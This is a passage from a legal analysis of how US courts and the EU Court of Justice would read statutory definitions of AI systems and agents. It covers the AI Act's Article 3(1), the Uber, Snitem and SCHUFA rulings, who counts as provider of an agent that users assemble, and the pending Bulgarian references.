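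*VanDerStok* would also help against a company that sold its agent in pieces. The company might sell a program that runs the loop, connections to payment and e-mail services, and access to a model, with a video showing the customer how to join them in 20 minutes. It would say that none of these products acts rationally by itself. A court could answer that "system" and "agent", like "weapon", are words for manufactured things and can describe an unfinished one whose purpose is clear. Section 238(g) has no phrase like "may readily be converted", but the majority applied the clause on frames to unfinished frames even though that clause has no such phrase either. This answer gets weaker as the customer has more left to do, and it would be much weaker for a model sold with no loop and no tools.

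The cases therefore favour the regulator against companies that sell working agents or nearly complete kits, but they favour a company that sells only a model. That company would usually still lose under the third limb, which names neural networks.

If a court read the fifth limb as literally as the Eighth Circuit read "computer", the regulator might win a reading so broad that it covers thermostats. *Duguid* suggests that judges would look for a narrower reading if thermostat owners faced penalties, and they could base it on the limb's list of methods.

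### A company whose technique is not on the list

A state might instead follow the EU's 2021 proposal and cover software built with machine learning or another named technique. If the list is closed, a company that uses something else has the strongest argument of the three. Facebook won unanimously because its equipment lacked one listed component, even though it sent automatic texts to people who did not want them. On the same reasoning, a law that listed only machine learning would not cover the planner, even if a learned program beside it chose the same routes. It would not matter much if the company had picked the older method to avoid the law, since arguments about evasion carry little weight after *Cargill*.

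The regulator's best reply is to point to the listed technique somewhere in the product. The court in the fishing-reel case judged the rifle together with the motor its owner had attached, and a court would probably judge the assistant agent together with its model, even if the travel company argued that it used no machine learning because it only rented the model. This is particularly likely if the statute covers systems that use a listed technique "in whole or in part".

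An open list helps the regulator more than a closed one. Canada's abandoned bill ended its list with "or another technique", much as the definition in *Kramer* ends with "or other high speed data processing device". If an American court read "another technique" in light of the techniques listed before it, the definition would cover a new method of training software but still exclude the refund script.

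Both open and closed lists of techniques cover today's agents built on language models. But if developers moved to a method that a closed list omitted, their agents could fall outside the law even as they became more capable. A court that followed *Duguid* would then tell the regulator to ask the legislature for a new list.

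## How the EU's Court of Justice reads definitions of technology

In the EU, a dispute over whether a system meets the AI Act's definition in Article 3(1) would usually start in a national court, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has final authority over what the definition means. The CJEU does not appear to have interpreted that definition yet. It has ruled on how a taxi app, a program for doctors and a credit score fit older definitions, and those rulings give some idea of how it would treat AI agents.

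### Wording, context and purpose

Most such questions reach the CJEU through a preliminary reference, in which a national judge who is unsure what an EU law means pauses the case and sends questions to the Court. The Court answers them, and the national judge then decides the case. The answer also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to the CJEU press release *The service provided by Uber connecting individuals with non-professional drivers is covered* (2017). If the Court told an Irish judge that a route search counts as inference, a Polish judge could not hold the opposite. Until the Court rules, courts and authorities in different countries may read Article 3(1) differently.

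In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU (2023) restated that a judge must consider a provision's wording, its context, and the objectives of the law it belongs to. Purpose therefore counts from the start, whereas the American majority in *Cargill* gave it little weight against the text. But purpose doesn't always favour the regulator. The European Commission describes the AI Act as promoting the uptake of AI while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, so a company can rely on the first aim and a regulator on the second.

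The Court reads an article in context, which includes the recitals. In *BT v Balgarska Narodna Banka*, a Bulgarian banking case, the CJEU held that recitals have no legal value of their own and that a recital could not add conditions to an article (Hubkova, 2021, *Judicial Review of EU Soft Law*). The Court still often uses recitals to choose between meanings that an article's words allow. The exclusion for software that runs on rules written solely by people appears in recital 12 but not in Article 3(1). A judge can therefore use the recital to work out what "infers" means in Article 3(1), but not to exclude a system that plainly infers.

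### How much the Commission's guidelines count

The CJEU's classic ruling on non-binding EU documents is *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989), in which a Brussels labour tribunal had asked about Commission recommendations on occupational diseases. The Court held that recommendations cannot create rights that individuals can rely on in national courts, but that those courts are "bound to take them into consideration", especially when they supplement binding EU rules. The AI guidelines are a Commission communication, not a formal recommendation, but the same duty probably applies because the Act requires the Commission to write them.

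A national judge must therefore consider the guidelines but may reject them. The CJEU can go further, as it did in *BT*. The European Banking Authority had treated the Bulgarian central bank's decision to place a failing bank under special supervision as equivalent to a finding that deposits were unavailable. EU legislation required an express finding, so the Court declared that part of the Authority's recommendation invalid. Hubkova calls this the first such ruling, but notes that the Court invalidated only part of the finding that EU law had been breached and none of the recommended measures.

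A company that relies on one of the exclusions in the Commission's guidelines therefore takes a risk. Suppose a bank reads paragraph 42 as exempting logistic regression and never prepares its credit-scoring system for the high-risk rules. If the CJEU later holds that the system is AI, its interpretation will normally apply from the date the rules took effect, not from the date of the judgment, so the bank could have been in breach for years. The bank might argue for a lower fine because it followed official guidance, but the guidelines give it little assurance. They introduce the exclusions by stating that some systems "may nevertheless fall outside" the definition, warn against applying the definition mechanically, and rule out any automatic determination.

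### The taxi app

In 2014 Elite Taxi, an association of taxi drivers in Barcelona, sued Uber's Spanish company for unfair competition. Neither Uber nor its non-professional drivers had the licences that local rules required. EU law limits the restrictions that member states can place on an "information society service", meaning one supplied electronically, from a distance, at a customer's individual request and usually for payment. The Barcelona court thought that if Uber provided only such a service, working without a licence could not count as unfair. If Uber provided transport, Spain could require a licence.

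In *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), the CJEU accepted that an app that passes booking information between passengers and drivers meets, in principle, the definition of an "information society service". It ruled against Uber because Uber did more than that. Uber selected drivers who would not have offered rides without the app, and whose rides passengers would not otherwise have used. It also had "decisive influence" over the conditions of the service, since it set at least the maximum fare, took the passenger's money before paying the driver, and could exclude drivers for poor conduct. The court therefore treated the app as part of an overall service whose main component was transport.

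The judges hardly discussed the purpose of the definition. They reached their result by classifying the whole service instead of the software.

### The prescribing software

France required a national certificate for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. Snitem, a trade association for medical technology companies, and Philips France asked the country's highest administrative court to annul the requirement. If the software was a "medical device" under EU law and carried the European CE mark, France could not demand a further certificate.

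One function of the software compared a patient's data with the drugs the doctor was considering and warned of contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. Because the software did not act on the human body, the French court asked the CJEU whether it could be a medical device. *When Does Stand-Alone Software Qualify as a Medical Device* (Minssen, Mimler and Mak) describes the CJEU's ruling as its first on whether stand-alone software is a medical device.

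In its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), the CJEU ruled that the software function was a medical device. The definition required that the manufacturer intend the product for a medical purpose, but not that the product act directly on the body. A recital to a 2007 amendment also showed that the legislators cared about what software was for. Requiring direct action would have excluded software that the amendment was meant to include. The Court reached this reading from the legislation, then noted that the Commission's guidelines confirmed it.

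A program that only stores patients' data is not a medical device, and neither is one that only displays the contraindications in a drug maker's instructions. General-purpose software does not become a medical device just because a hospital uses it. If a product has several modules, only those that meet the definition of a medical device need the CE mark, and the manufacturer has to identify which ones do.

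### The credit score

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said its customers made the actual decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a "decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A court in Wiesbaden asked whether calculating the score was itself such a decision.

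The CJEU held that when the credit agency SCHUFA produces a credit score, this is itself a "decision" under the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The GDPR does not define "decision", but one of its recitals describes the term broadly. The Court also thought that a narrow reading would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

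The result depended on the German court's finding that lenders refused credit in almost all cases where the score was low (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If lenders treated another agency's score as a minor factor, calculating it might not count as a decision. An Austrian court has now asked whether a shop that uses credit ratings itself makes an automated decision when it refuses to offer options such as payment in instalments (MLex, *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores*, 2025).

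### Where purpose did not extend a definition

Uber treated its app as separate from the ride, and SCHUFA treated its score as separate from the loan. In both cases, the Court considered the practical effect of the company's work. In Snitem, too, it did not matter that the software affected the patient only through a doctor.

The Court does not always read definitions broadly. It refused to treat Uber as an information society service, although the app fitted the wording of the definition. A broad reading also does not necessarily mean stricter control. Snitem's members wanted the EU definition to cover their software because that would free them from French certification.

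Purpose affected the Court's reading most where the text did not settle the question. The GDPR did not define "decision", and the definition of a medical device did not mention direct action. Where the text did set a condition, the Court applied it. A storage program is therefore not a medical device, even though losing a record of a patient's allergy can be as dangerous as miscalculating a dose. Likewise, a court can use the AI Act's purpose to decide what "infers" covers, but not to remove the requirement. The refund script would remain outside the definition even if it wrongly refused thousands of claims.

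### Does the planner infer?

One argument for covering the planner is that Article 3(1) names no technique, and the planner works out a route that nobody wrote. The context also supports coverage, because the Act's high-risk list includes dispatching emergency services, and someone waiting for an ambulance needs the same protection whether the software learned from data or searched a map. A broad reading would also do little harm, unlike the one rejected in *Duguid*, because the Act imposes few duties on systems outside its listed uses.

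The opposing argument relies on the sentence in recital 12 that separates AI from "simpler traditional software systems". People wrote every rule the planner follows, and navigation programs are traditional software. The drafting history offers some support, because earlier drafts named search and optimisation and the final recital does not. A judge could conclude that the legislators no longer wanted search to qualify automatically. The Commission also excludes classical heuristics, and under *Grimaldi* a national court must take that view into account.

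The argument for coverage seems somewhat better. The recital's exclusion would still apply to many programs even if it covered only those like the refund script. The recital's list of techniques is not exhaustive, so the omission of search proves little. The guidelines are also weaker evidence here than in Snitem, where two successive versions supported the Court's reading, because the AI guidelines are inconsistent about search.

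How the Court reads Article 3(1) may depend heavily on which product reaches it first. Judges would see the reasons for coverage more easily in a case about software whose search sent an ambulance to the wrong street than in one about late parcels. But the definition does not depend on what a system is used for, so a ruling on the ambulance software would also apply to a delivery planner that worked the same way.

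### An agent assembled by its user

Suppose a personnel manager rents access to a language model, downloads a free program that runs it in a loop, connects the two to the company's inbox and tells the resulting agent to rank job applicants. The combination is almost certainly an AI system even though no one sold it as one product, because Article 3(1) defines AI systems by what they do. Ranking applicants is also a high-risk use. It is less clear who the provider is, or whether there is one.

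The employer is one possible provider, because the Act's definition covers anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, including for their own use. The manager chose the parts, set the purpose and started using the agent. If that did not make the employer a provider, perhaps nobody would have to assess the agent before it ranked people. The Court refused to accept that kind of gap in SCHUFA.

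The employer could reply, like the manufacturer with its agent team, that connecting finished parts is not "developing" anything. It could add that it never put its name on the result. It could also cite SCHUFA in its favour. The Court placed the duty to explain on the company that knew how the score worked, and the employer knows no more about the language model than the bank knew about the score.

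If a company supplied the parts, it might be the provider instead. If it chose the model, wrote the connections, charged a monthly fee and could cut off customers who broke its rules, its role looks like Uber's "decisive influence", and a court might treat the customer's half-hour of assembly as unimportant. The supplier would respond that in Snitem, the manufacturer's intended purpose determined whether software was a medical device, so a company that sells general office tools should not become the provider of a recruitment system because one customer used them to recruit.

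Both arguments can be right, depending on the facts. A supplier that advertises its kit for ranking applicants should be the provider, even if customers have to assemble it. If the parts are general, the employer is the better choice for provider, especially if volunteers wrote the free program and have no contact with its users. This would be a heavy burden for a small company, but the company decided to let the agent rank applicants.

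### The Bulgarian references

The Sofia District Court made the first reference to the CJEU on the AI Act, Case C-806/24, on 25 November 2024. The telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria was suing a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025), the customer argued that the company's automatic fee calculation fell under Article 86(1) of the Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems.

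*Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists 17 questions. The Sofia court asked whether customers may know which algorithm produced their bills, whether a judge can demand the source code, and whether lawyers "with high moral and ethical standards" must be involved in such systems. Several other questions concern only charges for ending a contract early. None of the 17 concerns the definition of an AI system. The CJEU could probably answer the questions on Article 86(1) without settling that definition, because telephone billing is not on the list of high-risk uses.

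The case was still before the Court in May 2026, according to *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026), and no ruling appears to have followed. On 18 December 2025, the Court found a second reference in the same dispute manifestly inadmissible because the Sofia court had not supplied enough information (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). A judge who wants a ruling on Article 3(1) will therefore have to explain how the software works and why the answer affects the case.

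Another reference from the same court, Case C-245/25, comes closer to the definition. In a dispute between two insurers, an expert witness used software to prepare a report. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026), evidently about the same case, describes the software as simulating a road accident from data the expert enters. The Sofia court asks whether the software is a high-risk AI system under the heading for the administration of justice.

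EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, argues that, read literally, that heading does not cover the expert's software. The heading covers systems intended for use by judicial authorities or on their behalf, and an expert is not a judicial authority. The paper suggests that SCHUFA could support the opposite answer if the judge draws strongly on the software's output. But "intended" is a condition in the text, like the manufacturer's medical purpose in Snitem, so SCHUFA may not be enough if the software's maker never meant it for court work.

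The simulation must be an AI system before it can be high-risk. The Sofia court says only that it generates automated outcomes "or" uses elements of AI. If it just solves equations that engineers wrote, it may not infer anything in the Act's sense. The CJEU could leave the Sofia court to check whether it does, or decline to answer because the high-risk rules do not yet apply. Smith thought neither Bulgarian case could yet succeed on Article 86. A dispute about a prohibited practice would not face this timing problem, because the definition and the prohibitions have both applied since 2 February 2025.
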